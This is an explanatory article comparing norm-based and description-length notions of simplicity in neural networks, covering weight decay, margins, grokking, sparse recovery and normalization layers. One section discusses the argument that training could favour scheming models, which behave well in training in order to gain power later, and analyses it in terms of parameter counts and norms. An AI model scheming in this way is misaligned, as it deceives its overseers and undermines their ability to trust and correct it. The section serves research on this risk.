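# When the lowest-norm neural network is not the one with the shortest description

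## What is being ranked: norms, parameter counts and description length

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that reproduce a set of examples, and in a large network many different settings do so equally well. Researchers often argue that the simplest setting is more likely to be the one training finds, or the one that works on new inputs. "Simplest" can mean at least two things here. A solution may be simple because its weights are small, or because it can be written down briefly, with few weights or few bits. The two meanings often agree. When they disagree, there is a specific mechanism that a few lines of arithmetic can usually show.

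### Networks with many exact fits

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. In much of the theory that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias gives 5 on the input (3, 1) and 0 on the input (1, 3). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

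Every training example puts a condition on the weights. An overparameterized network has more weights than conditions, so there is typically a whole surface of weight settings that meet all of them. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives about the smallest possible case: a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with inputs 1 and 1 and target 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, so (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) are all interpolating solutions, meaning settings that fit every training example exactly. They can give different outputs on other inputs. For inputs 3 and 4, they give 7, 8 and 3 respectively.

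Networks in experiments have far more room than this. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on about 4,650 equations. It had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the input symbols, or about 86 per equation.

Interpolating solutions can be ranked by L0, the number of non-zero weights; L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values; or L2, the square root of the sum of their squares. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. People usually drop the square root and compare squared L2.) The solution (0, 2) has L0 = 1, L1 = 2 and L2 = 2, while (1, 1) has L0 = 2, L1 = 2 and L2 ≈ 1.41. The first is therefore smaller under L0, the second is smaller under L2, and they tie under L1. The solution (1, 1) performs addition, which was the task Musat had in mind. But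 the same example would also fit the task "double the second input", and the low-L2 solution would then be wrong.

### Three things "short" can mean

Program length is a property of a function f. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, also called the Kolmogorov complexity of f and usually written K(f). It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. No procedure computes K(f) in general, but any program that computes f gives an upper bound on K(f).

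A particular network's code length is the number of bits needed to write down its weights, including the digits of each weight, under a stated code. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses a code that stores weights as fractions. The weight 0.1 takes few bits in this code because it is stored as 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes many bits because it is stored as 1117/50,000.

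Parameter count is the same as the L0 norm, and it roughly approximates code length because fewer weights usually take fewer bits. But as Abudy and colleagues note, a single weight could in principle store an entire corpus of text in its digits.

Suppose a network has a million inputs and gives each the weight 0.001, so its parameter count is a million. At 16 bits per weight, its code length is 16 million bits, although a code that allows "repeat this a million times" would need only a few dozen. A program that computes the same function is short by any measure, since it only has to add up the inputs and divide by a thousand. The table compares this network with two others that have only one weight each.

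| Weights | L0 | L1 | L2 | Shortest full description of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million weights of 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | A short phrase |
| One weight of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | One digit |
| One weight near 0.5, with a million random decimal digits | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 3.3 million bits |

The third network has the smallest L1 and L2 norms, ties for the smallest parameter count, and has by far the longest description.

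These extreme cases were made up to separate the measures, but the measures also separate in experiments. Abudy and colleagues took a small recurrent network that perfectly predicts strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Its code length, including the wiring, was 139 bits. Starting from this network, they ran a genetic search, which mutates networks and keeps the best scorers. The search ended at 139 bits with code length as the penalty, at 460 with an L1 penalty, and at 600 with an L2 penalty, where the loss on test strings was 11.4% above the optimum. Much of the growth under L2 came from the freedom to add neurons. When the search could change only the values of weights and biases, the L2 run ended at 268 bits and its test loss was within 0.1% of the optimum. So a search for low L2 norm can keep predictions close to optimal, but it lengthened the description in both settings.

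### One function, many networks

Program length ranks functions, whereas L0, L1, L2 and code length rank implementations, and a function has many implementations. For example, suppose a network has a single ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. If we add two copies of this neuron and change their outgoing weights to 3 and −3, their contributions cancel, so the function and its program length stay the same. But L0 rises from 2 to 6, and squared L2 rises from 2 to 22.

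A norm ranks networks, so comparing it with description length requires turning it into a ranking of functions. The natural way is to define the norm of a function as the smallest norm of any network that computes it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses this definition and proves that, for one class of networks with constant-precision weights, the minimum norm grows at the same rate as program length divided by its logarithm. The minimum depends on which networks are allowed, and the network with the smallest L2 norm for a function may not have the smallest L0 norm. Training is also not guaranteed to find the network with the smallest norm for the function it learns.

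### Margin, and why a large one means a small norm

A classifier gives each possible answer a score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones, and its margin on a dataset is the smallest of these margins. If its margin on the training set is positive, the network gets every training example right.

In a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies every score, and hence the margin, by cᴰ, so a positive margin can be enlarged just by scaling up the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore study the normalized margin g = q/‖θ‖ᴰ, where q is the margin (taken to be positive), θ is the weights and ‖θ‖ is their L2 norm. Scaling the weights leaves g unchanged. They also give a short proof that maximizing g is the same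 as minimizing ‖θ‖ at a fixed margin.

1. Multiplying θ by α turns the margin into αᴰq, which reaches 1 when α = q^(−1/D).
2. The norm at that point is ‖θ‖ · q^(−1/D), which equals g^(−1/D).
3. This falls as g rises, so the weights with the largest normalized margin are the ones that reach margin 1 at the smallest norm.

Suppose one two-layer network has norm 3 and margin 18, and another has norm 2 and margin 4. Their normalized margins are 2 and 1. The first network has the larger norm, but when both are scaled to a margin of 1, its norm is 0.71 and the second's is 1. For classifiers, "lowest norm" in this sense always means lowest among networks that reach a given margin. Without that condition, one could shrink the weights of any correct classifier towards zero without changing its answers.

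### How training comes to favour small norm

Weight decay is the direct way to lower the norm. In its original form, it adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared L2 norm of the weights to the training loss, where λ sets the strength. The gradient of that penalty is λ times the weights, so each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) before subtracting the usual loss-gradient term. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9999. If the gradient of the original loss were zero, ten thousand such steps would shrink a weight to 37% of its starting value.

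Musat's two-weight model shows how weight decay acts among exact fits. Training starts at (−1, 1). Fitting the example raises both weights equally, so within about ten steps the model is close to (0, 2), where the loss is nearly zero. After that, decay is almost the only force left, and over a few hundred steps it moves the weights along the line of exact fits to about (1, 1). Musat proves more generally that, in the limit of infinitesimal steps and vanishing decay, a smooth network that has fitted its data moves along the set of exact fits in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The proof needs vanishing decay because decay of finite strength keeps the network slightly short of an exact fit. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) works out the one-weight case. With a loss of ½(w − 2)² and λ = 0.1, its formula gives a final weight of about 1.82 instead of 2.

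Training can also favor small weights indirectly, without weight decay. Lyu and Li prove that once gradient descent on a standard classification loss has fitted the data, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The norm grows very slowly but without limit, so the weights become small only relative to the margin. The direction they settle in satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the norm at margin 1. In a deep network, these conditions do not guarantee a global minimum, and Lyu and Li say that counterexamples are easy to construct.

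This carries over less well than one might hope to the way people train large models. AdamW, long the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size and applies the shrinking step separately. As Apte notes, this is no longer equivalent to adding a squared-L2 penalty to the loss. For Adam without weight decay, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, find that the kind of solution it favours depends on the learning rate. If the rate falls fast enough, Adam favours a large margin relative to the single largest weight, not relative to the L2 norm. If the rate is constant, they prove for deep linear networks (networks without the ReLU) with more than two layers that no squared norm, nor any other non-trivial convex measure, describes what Adam favours across all runs. Each run maximizes its own weighted L2 margin, with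 a weighting that depends on the run's history.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) tries to cover several optimizers, including AdamW and the newer Muon, by assuming only that each step shrinks the squared norm by a fixed fraction, apart from some bounded growth. That assumption alone puts an upper bound on the norm but doesn't show that training minimizes it. The purpose of weight decay has also changed. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that λ = 0.1 is more or less the default for language models, and that in pretraining, where a model often sees its data only once, decay serves mainly to keep optimization stable. "Training favours low L2" is therefore a theorem about gradient descent and weak decay under stated conditions, and a rough approximation for frontier models.

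### Parity, modular addition and grokking

Two small tasks are useful for comparing the rankings because each has a one-line rule. The parity task is to determine whether an odd or even number of chosen input bits are set. If the chosen bits are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 has three of them set, so the answer is odd. The modular addition task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, the numbers 60 and 50 give 13.

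Either task can also be solved on the training data with a lookup table, which stores the training answers and has no rule for new inputs. Modular addition with p = 97 has 9,409 possible questions. Storing the answers to half of them takes about 31,000 bits, at 6.6 bits per answer, while the rule fits on one line of code. Both solutions interpolate the training data, so the training loss can't be used to distinguish them.

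Neural networks sometimes generalize only long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon Power and colleagues named grokking. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training set was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

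There is a fair amount of evidence that weight decay contributes to grokking by slowly replacing a lookup table with a rule that needs smaller weights, but this is only part of the explanation. The famous million-step run used no weight decay. In a comparison on a different task, Power and colleagues found that decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, relative to most other interventions. Decay towards the network's initial weights also helped, though less than decay towards zero, so they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) tied grokking to the weight norm and induced it on images, language and molecules. It also found that test loss plotted against norm is typically U-shaped, so past some point a smaller norm makes test loss worse.

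In the same experiments, the networks never generalized on the rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the step budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. They memorized the training data instead, although the program for this rule is only a few symbols longer than the one for x + y. A longer run might have found the rule, or the rule might require a large weight norm. The experiment does not settle which, but it shows that having a short program was not enough for the networks to learn the rule within the budget.

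### The simplicity argument about scheming

The choice of measure matters for a dispute in AI safety about scheming models, which behave well in training in order to gain power later. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines the argument that training favours simple solutions and that, because a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, the simplest goal available is likely to be a schemer's. He considers two measures of simplicity: the length of the model's algorithm rewritten as code, and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. He sets aside a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand", because it makes the argument trivial. He mostly uses the parameter count, since parameters are what training has to allocate, and on that measure the schemer's advantage looks tiny. If a model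 has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, pointing to one of them takes about 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit a schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. A later post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, also counts parameters, but its argument is that a single general motive, such as scheming or seeking reward, might need fewer of them than a collection of motives for separate contexts. It adds that earlier discussions usually meant the simplicity of the goal in isolation, not of the whole configuration of weights. Hubinger, whose version of the argument Carlsmith discusses, concedes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the biases of training are poorly understood, so he works through two different stories about them. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so a model that saves 50 parameters could have a lower,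 equal or higher norm.

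## How L0, L1 and L2 choose different solutions to a linear problem

In Musat's two-weight example, L0 and L2 had different winners and L1 was tied. A linear model with nine features and two training examples is enough to give each norm its own winner. Both examples have target 1. Each feature has a column that lists its values on the two examples, and the model multiplies every column by a weight and adds up the results. The weights interpolate the data if the total is (1, 1). The columns are:

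- one shared column, (0.4, 0.4);
- two unit columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1);
- six weaker columns, three of them (0.9, 0) and three (0, 0.9).

The solution with the lowest L0 norm uses only the shared column, with a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Every other column contains a zero, so none of them can produce (1, 1) by itself.

The solution with the lowest L1 norm follows from the sum of each column's two entries, which is 0.8 for the shared column, 1 for a unit column and 0.9 for a weaker one. The target's entries add up to 2, so the weights times these sums must also total 2. Each unit of weight contributes at most 1 to that total, so the L1 norm is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if all the weight is on the unit columns. The solution therefore has a weight of 1 on each unit column.

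The same sums also give the solution with the lowest L2 norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total of 2 is at most the L2 norm of the weights times the L2 norm of the nine sums. The squared sums add up to 0.64 + 2 + 4.86 = 7.5, so the squared L2 norm of the weights is at least 4/7.5, or about 0.533. Equality requires weights proportional to the sums, which means about 0.213 on the shared column, 0.267 on each unit column and 0.24 on each weaker one. These weights reach the target, since the first coordinate is 0.4 × 0.213 + 0.267 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.24 = 1 up to rounding, and the second is the same by symmetry.

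| Solution | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared column only | **1** | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Two unit columns | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| Six weaker columns only | 6 | 2.22 | 0.82 |
| All nine columns | 9 | 2.19 | **0.533** |

On a new input where the shared feature is 1 and the rest are 0, the L0, L1 and L2 solutions output 2.5, 0 and 0.21, respectively. Describing the L0 solution takes one column and one number, while the L1 solution takes two columns and the number 1. The L2 solution needs a weight for every column, and in the fraction code of Abudy and colleagues those weights are 16/75, 4/15 and 6/25.

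Plain gradient descent on this model, started from zero, ends at the nine-column solution, which has the lowest L2 norm, even without weight decay. Each step changes the weights by a linear combination of the two training inputs, and the nine-column solution is the only exact fit that is such a combination.

### Splitting a weight over copies

The six weaker columns matter so much under L2 because they are copies of each other. Suppose a feature needs a weight of 1, and the model has n identical copies of it. Giving each copy a weight of 1/n leaves the output unchanged. Squared L2 falls to n × (1/n)² = 1/n, L1 stays at 1, and L0 rises to n. With 100 copies, the three scores are 0.01, 1 and 100.

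Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that any strictly convex penalty, such as squared L2, gives two identical features equal weights. For squared L2, this is because replacing weights a and b with their average lowers the sum of squares by (a − b)²/2. Under L1, any division of the same total between the two copies gives the same penalty, as long as neither weight changes sign, so the solution is not unique. If the weaker columns in the example had been exact copies of the unit columns, L1 would have had infinitely many solutions.

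Minimizing the L2 norm can favor many copies of a weak feature over a single strong one. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and n identical features each have strength s, where s is below 1. To produce an output of 1, the strong feature needs a weight of 1, and the weak features need a total weight of 1/s. The strong feature's L1 norm and squared L2 norm are both 1. The weak features have an L1 norm of 1/s however many there are, which is always greater than 1. But if the weight is split evenly among them, their squared L2 norm is 1/(ns²), which is less than 1 once n exceeds 1/s². Two copies are enough at strength 0.9, and 101 at strength 0.1. The best L2 solution uses the strong feature as well, because spreading the weight over more features reduces the norm further. The L2 norm puts no limit on this spreading, though the finite precision of stored weights eventually does.

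### Corners and round balls

L1 produces zeros and L2 doesn't because their norm balls, the sets of weights whose norm is at most r, have different shapes. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) gives the standard picture for two weights, comparing the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 constraint, with ridge regression, the L2 version. The L1 ball is a square with its corners on the axes, and the L2 ball is a disc.

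If a single training example requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the exact fits form a line, and the lowest-norm fit is the point where a ball growing from the origin first touches it. The L1 ball first touches it at the corner (1, 0), where L1 is 1. The L2 ball first touches it at (0.8, 0.4), where squared L2 is 0.8 and L1 is 1.2. The L2 ball is a disc, so it first touches a line at a point with a zero coordinate only when the line is parallel to an axis, which here would require one of the features to be zero on the example. The L1 ball is a tilted square, so it first touches a line at a corner unless the line is parallel to one of its sides. The line in Musat's condition, w₁ + w₂ = 2, is parallel to a side, which is why L1 was tied there.

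With more weights, the corners of the L1 ball have one non-zero weight, points along its edges have two, and so on. At least one L1 minimizer always has no more non-zero weights than there are training examples. The nine-column problem had two training examples, and its L1 minimizer had two non-zero weights.

Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to L1 but only 0.0001 to squared L2, so under L2 a feature that helps even slightly is worth including. Tibshirani works out how each method changes ordinary least-squares weights when the features are uncorrelated. Ridge, the L2 method, divides every weight by the same factor. The lasso, the L1 method, subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's size and stops at zero. Subset selection, the L0 method, keeps the large weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Starting from weights of 3, 1 and 0.2, ridge with a factor of 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and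 0.1. The lasso with a threshold of 0.5 gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and subset selection with the same threshold gives 3, 1 and 0.

People often minimize L1 instead of L0 because minimizing L1 is a convex problem, while minimizing L0 exactly is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently). But the two can lead to different solutions. In the nine-column problem, the one-column solution does not minimize L1 because that column's entries are small, so its weight has to be large. If the entries were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the weight would be 1.67 and the one-column solution would minimize both L1 and L0. The L1 solution changes when the entries reach 0.5.

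### How many examples each norm needs

The choice of norm affects how much data a learner needs. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) analyse a task with d features, each +1 or −1 at random. The correct label is the majority vote of an odd number k of these features, some possibly with their signs flipped. They bound the error of two linear classifiers that fit the training data, one with the largest margin relative to its L2 norm and the other relative to its L1 norm.

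1. The true rule has k weights of ±1. Its score is a sum of an odd number of ±1s, so it is never closer to zero than 1.
2. The rule's L2 norm is √k and its L1 norm is k. Its margin is therefore at least 1/√k relative to L2 and 1/k relative to L1, and the best classifier under each norm does at least as well on the training data.
3. Linear rules of norm 1 have some capacity to fit purely random labels on n examples. That capacity is at most √(d/n) for L2, which can draw on all d features at once, and at most √(2 ln(2d)/n) for L1.
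4. Up to a term that doesn't depend on d or k, test error is at most four times capacity divided by margin. This gives 4√(kd/n) for L2 and 4k√(2 ln(2d)/n) for L1.

So on the order of kd examples are enough for L2, and on the order of k² log d are enough for L1. With d = 100,000 and k = 3, kd is 300,000 and k² log d is about 100.

These figures show how the bounds scale and aren't forecasts of error. With 256 examples, the L1 bound is 3.7, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bounds are also only upper limits, so they don't prove that L2 needs more data. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves a lower bound for rotationally invariant learners, whose predictions don't change when all training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. L2-penalized logistic regression is rotationally invariant because rotation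 doesn't change an L2 norm, so the penalty treats the original features no differently from rotated combinations of them. For any such learner, there is a task with a single relevant feature on which the number of examples needed grows at least linearly with the number of features. For L1-penalized logistic regression, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, L1 kept its error low with up to 1,000 features, while L2's error rapidly approached 50%.

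Ng's list of rotationally invariant learners includes multilayer networks trained by backpropagation from spherically symmetric random initial weights. The list doesn't cover networks whose wiring ties each weight to one feature, or optimizers like Adam that rescale each weight's step separately.

L1's advantage also depends on k being small. With d = 1,000 and k = 500, kd is 500,000 but k² ln d is about 1.7 million. On these bounds, L2 becomes the better choice once k exceeds roughly d/ln d, which is about 145 features in this example.

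### A network that moves from L2 to L1

Lyu and colleagues show how the L1 and L2 norms can be related in one architecture, the diagonal linear network. Its output is linear in the input, but the effective weight on each feature is built from two trained weights, as w = u² − v². For a given w, u² + v² is smallest when either u or v is zero, and it then equals |w|. For example, an effective weight of 4 gives u² + v² = 4 with u = 2 and v = 0, but 6 with u = √5 and v = 1. The smallest squared L2 norm of the trained weights is therefore the L1 norm of the effective weights, so ordinary weight decay on this network acts as an L1 penalty on the effective weights. In ReLU networks, weight decay has a similar effect on whole neurons, which is derived in a later section.

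But the L1 preference takes effect late. Suppose training starts with every u and v at the same large value α, so all the effective weights are zero. Raising u and lowering v by w/(4α) then produces an effective weight w. The total squared movement is proportional to the sum of the w², so the exact fit closest to the start is roughly the one whose effective weights have the smallest L2 norm. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the common value exponentially, from α to about 1 after a training time of ln(α)/λ, which is about 4,600 for α = 100 and λ = 0.001. After that, the argument about small movements no longer holds. Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch is sharp for large α. Shortly before that time, the network is the classifier with the largest L2 margin, and shortly after it, the network reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest L1 margin. As in the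 work of Lyu and Li, these conditions do not guarantee a global optimum.

In one experiment, a network was trained on the majority-vote task with 256 examples and 100,000 features, of which 3 mattered. It fitted the training data very quickly but failed on new inputs. Much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and this case is simple enough to explain. The true rule has a short description, since picking 3 features out of 100,000 and giving each a sign takes about 50 bits.

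Lyu and colleagues then built a task that reverses the outcome. The true rule was a random direction, with some weight on every feature, and a wide gap of 25 separated the two classes along that direction. With 32 training examples, the network reached 100% test accuracy early on, but after much longer training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. They call this "misgrokking". A random direction with L2 norm 1 has an L1 norm of about 0.8√d, or 80 with 10,000 features, so its L1 margin would be only about 0.16. With that many features to choose from, some sparse combination that happens to fit the 32 labels can have a larger L1 margin. The late solution is wrong, but it needs no more than 32 non-zero effective weights, so it has a smaller parameter count and a lower norm in the trained weights than the true rule.

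The solution that training reaches depends heavily on the size of the initial weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) follows a similar network on a regression task with weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴. The network first fits the data at a high norm, then its norm starts to fall around time 1/λ = 10,000 and reaches the minimum by about 100,000. Starting from much smaller weights leads to the same solution without any weight decay. Earlier proofs that small initial weights favor almost sparse solutions assumed infinitesimal steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the result to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, with any number of layers.

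### Sparse recovery without L2

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) study what an L2 penalty achieves when the network's structure does not turn it into an L1 penalty. Their task is sparse recovery, which means reconstructing a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums of its entries. Their list had 100 entries, 5 of them non-zero, and they supplied 30 sums. With a small L1 penalty, gradient descent fitted the sums early and recovered the true list much later. They prove that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty's strength.

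With an L2 penalty, gradient descent converges to the ridge solution. That solution is a combination of the 30 measurement vectors, so it misses any part of the true list that lies outside their span. More training or data-independent tuning doesn't recover the missing part, which for random measurements is on average 70% of the list's squared length. When training starts from large weights, the test error can still drop abruptly because weight decay removes what is left of the initial weights, but it doesn't drop to zero. Notsawo and colleagues borrow the phrase "grokking without understanding" for this.

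They also find that depth can replace the L1 penalty. If the model multiplies several trained weights to make each effective weight, and those weights start small, it recovers the sparse list without explicit regularization. More layers reduce the error but make training take longer. A related calculation shows how depth changes the effect of weight decay. With L factors per feature, the squared L2 norm of the factors that make an effective weight w is smallest when they all have equal size, and that minimum is L|w|^(2/L). With one factor, splitting an effective weight of 1 equally between two identical features halves the total from 1 to 0.5. With two factors, the total stays at 2, and with three it rises from 3 to 3.78. An L2 penalty on the trained weights therefore favors spreading the weight across identical features in a plain linear model, but favors using only one of them when there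 are three factors.

Notsawo and colleagues then train a small ReLU network on modular addition, using 40% of the sums modulo 97. With an L1 penalty and no weight decay, the network fitted the training set first and generalized later, as networks with weight decay do. Its L2 norm rose during training without harming test accuracy. They conclude that the L2 norm is not a reliable indicator of generalization when training favours another property.

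Other experiments give mixed evidence. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction with a steadily rising L2 norm and no weight decay, although its networks learned from a teacher network that had already grokked. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the norm fell in all six configurations, and the five networks of the same width grokked at nearly the same norm. But weight decay was driving the norm down in these experiments, so they can't show that a network without weight decay needs to reach that norm.

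A rising norm is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a classifier, it may only reflect larger scores, not a larger norm at a fixed margin. Under an L1 penalty, the L2 norm may also rise because weight is concentrated in fewer parameters. Replacing four weights of 0.5 with a single weight of 1.5, for example, lowers L1 from 2 to 1.5 and raises L2 from 1 to 1.5. The experiment does rule out the simple rule that a network generalizes when its raw L2 norm falls.

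### Different targets, different winners

None of the norms is right for every target. Tibshirani showed this for linear regression in 1996, using simulations with eight correlated features and 20 noisy observations. The table gives the median error for three kinds of true rule, with the strength of each method tuned by the same kind of cross-validation.

| True weights | Subset selection (L0) | Lasso (L1) | Ridge (L2) |
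|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 5, seven zeros | **0.64** | 0.89 | 3.53 |
| Weights of 3, 1.5 and 2, five zeros | 2.44 | **2.43** | 3.21 |
| Eight weights of 0.85 | 9.05 | 5.30 | **2.30** |

The lasso's lead in the middle row is negligible here, though tuning it differently lowered its error to 1.93. The differences are clear in the outer rows, where L2 does worst if there is one large true effect and L0 does worst if there are many small ones.

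Minimising any of the three norms also fails to recover some targets with short descriptions. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table, scaled down by a constant, from 5% of its entries. If each entry is a separate weight, the exact fit that minimises L0, L1 and L2 is a lookup table that copies the known entries and puts zero everywhere else. Their model produced this table early in training. But it stored the table as products of matrices, and weight decay on those matrices favours tables of low rank, which can be built by multiplying a few lists of numbers. The multiplication table has rank one because a single list of 97 numbers generates all of it, although almost none of its entries are zero. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps and found the rest after about a million.

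## Why rescaling and normalization layers change the norm but not the function

In a linear model with one weight per feature, changing a weight changes the output for some input. In a network with several layers, weights multiply each other, so one weight can grow while another shrinks to compensate. This changes the norm, sometimes greatly, without changing the function.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

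Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So if we multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weights by c, the network computes the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "scale orbit" for the set of all weight settings that such rescalings connect. Each hidden neuron has its own c, so a network with 8,000 hidden neurons has 8,000 free choices of scale.

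Let A be the L2 norm of a neuron's input weights (with the bias) and B the L2 norm of its output weights. After rescaling, the neuron contributes c²A² + B²/c² to the squared norm, which has no upper limit because c can be as large as we like. The lower limit follows from rewriting the sum:

c²A² + B²/c² = (cA − B/c)² + 2AB.

The squared term is zero when c² = B/A, so the minimum is 2AB. At that point the two sides have equal norms.

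Balancing can reverse a ranking. Suppose a training example has features 4 and 1 and target 4. A neuron that reads the first feature fits it with an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1. A neuron that reads the second feature fits it with weights of 2 and 2. Their squared norms are 100.01 and 8, so the second looks far cheaper. But the weights 10 and 0.1 have product 1, so they balance at 1 and 1 with a squared norm of 2, while the second neuron is already balanced and stays at 8. The L1 ranking flips too, from 10.1 against 4 to 2 against 4. L0 is 2 throughout. (The product AB also explains why weight decay acts like an L1 penalty on neurons, which the next section derives.)

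### Whether training balances the weights

With infinitesimal steps and no weight decay, gradient descent changes A² and B² by equal amounts, so an unbalanced neuron keeps the same gap between them. Weight decay shrinks both at the same rate, so the gap decays exponentially. After a training time of 1/λ, the gap falls to 14% of its starting value.

This argument doesn't carry over to Adam, because Adam uses per-weight step sizes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) reports that weight decay does not restore balance in transformers. In deep layers of the language model Pythia 410M, the norms of paired query and key matrices came to differ by a factor of up to about 6. A factor of 6 makes the pair's squared norm about three times its balanced minimum. But *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) finds eight public models much closer to balance. Their paired matrices need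 scale factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance them, so their squared norm is at most about 6% above the minimum.

The raw norm of a network's weights can affect what the network learns later, even when it gives no information about the function the network computes now. In one experiment, Kim trained a 124-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps, then unbalanced its matrix pairs by rescaling them, more strongly in deeper layers. This changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After another 5,000 steps with a fresh optimizer, the rescaled model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the untouched model. Periodic rebalancing brought it back to 20.85.

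### Normalization layers

Normalization layers remove the scale of a list of numbers. The three common kinds differ in what goes into the list and what they do to it:

- Batch normalization takes one neuron's sums on all the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.
- Layer normalization does the same to the sums of all the neurons in a layer on a single example.
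- RMS normalization also works on a single example, but it subtracts nothing and divides by the root mean square.

Suppose two neurons have weights 3 and 4 on a single input, and the input is 1. Their sums are 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a root mean square of 3.54. Layer normalization turns them into −1 and 1, and RMS normalization turns them into 0.85 and 1.13. A trained gain usually then multiplies these values. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the sums and all three statistics are ten times smaller, so the normalized values are the same. The squared L2 norm of the weights falls from 25 to 0.25, and dividing the weights by ten again would reduce it to 0.0025.

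The norm of these weights can therefore get as close to zero as we like without changing the function. The same is true of every other function the layer can compute, so neither L2 nor L1 can be used to rank them, but L0, the number of nonzero weights, still can. Setting the weight 3 to zero lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and changes the RMS-normalized values to 0 and 1.41. In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant, so the invariance is not exact at very small scales.

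Layer and RMS normalization require the whole layer to shrink together. Shrinking only the 3 to 0.3 changes the RMS-normalized values to 0.11 and 1.41. Batch normalization treats each neuron separately, so each neuron's weights can shrink independently. (Layer normalization can also amplify a weak signal, and the section on parity returns to how this trades off against the norm.)

Van Laarhoven (2017) concludes in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that an L2 penalty on normalized weights does not make the function simpler. Penalizing the gains doesn't help much either. In a ReLU network, the next normalization layer cancels any change in their scale, so the penalty has a real effect only on the last layer's gains.

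### Weight decay as a learning rate

Weight decay still affects normalized weights, because it changes how fast they turn. The argument for plain gradient descent has three steps:

1. The loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w.
2. If w is ten times longer, the same step turns it ten times less, so the gradient is also ten times smaller.
3. With learning rate η, one update therefore turns w by an angle proportional to η/‖w‖².

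Van Laarhoven calls η/‖w‖² the effective learning rate. With η = 0.1, this rate is 0.004 for the weights (3, 4) and 0.4 for (0.3, 0.4). Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so its effective rate is η/‖w‖, which is 0.02 and 0.2 for the same weights.

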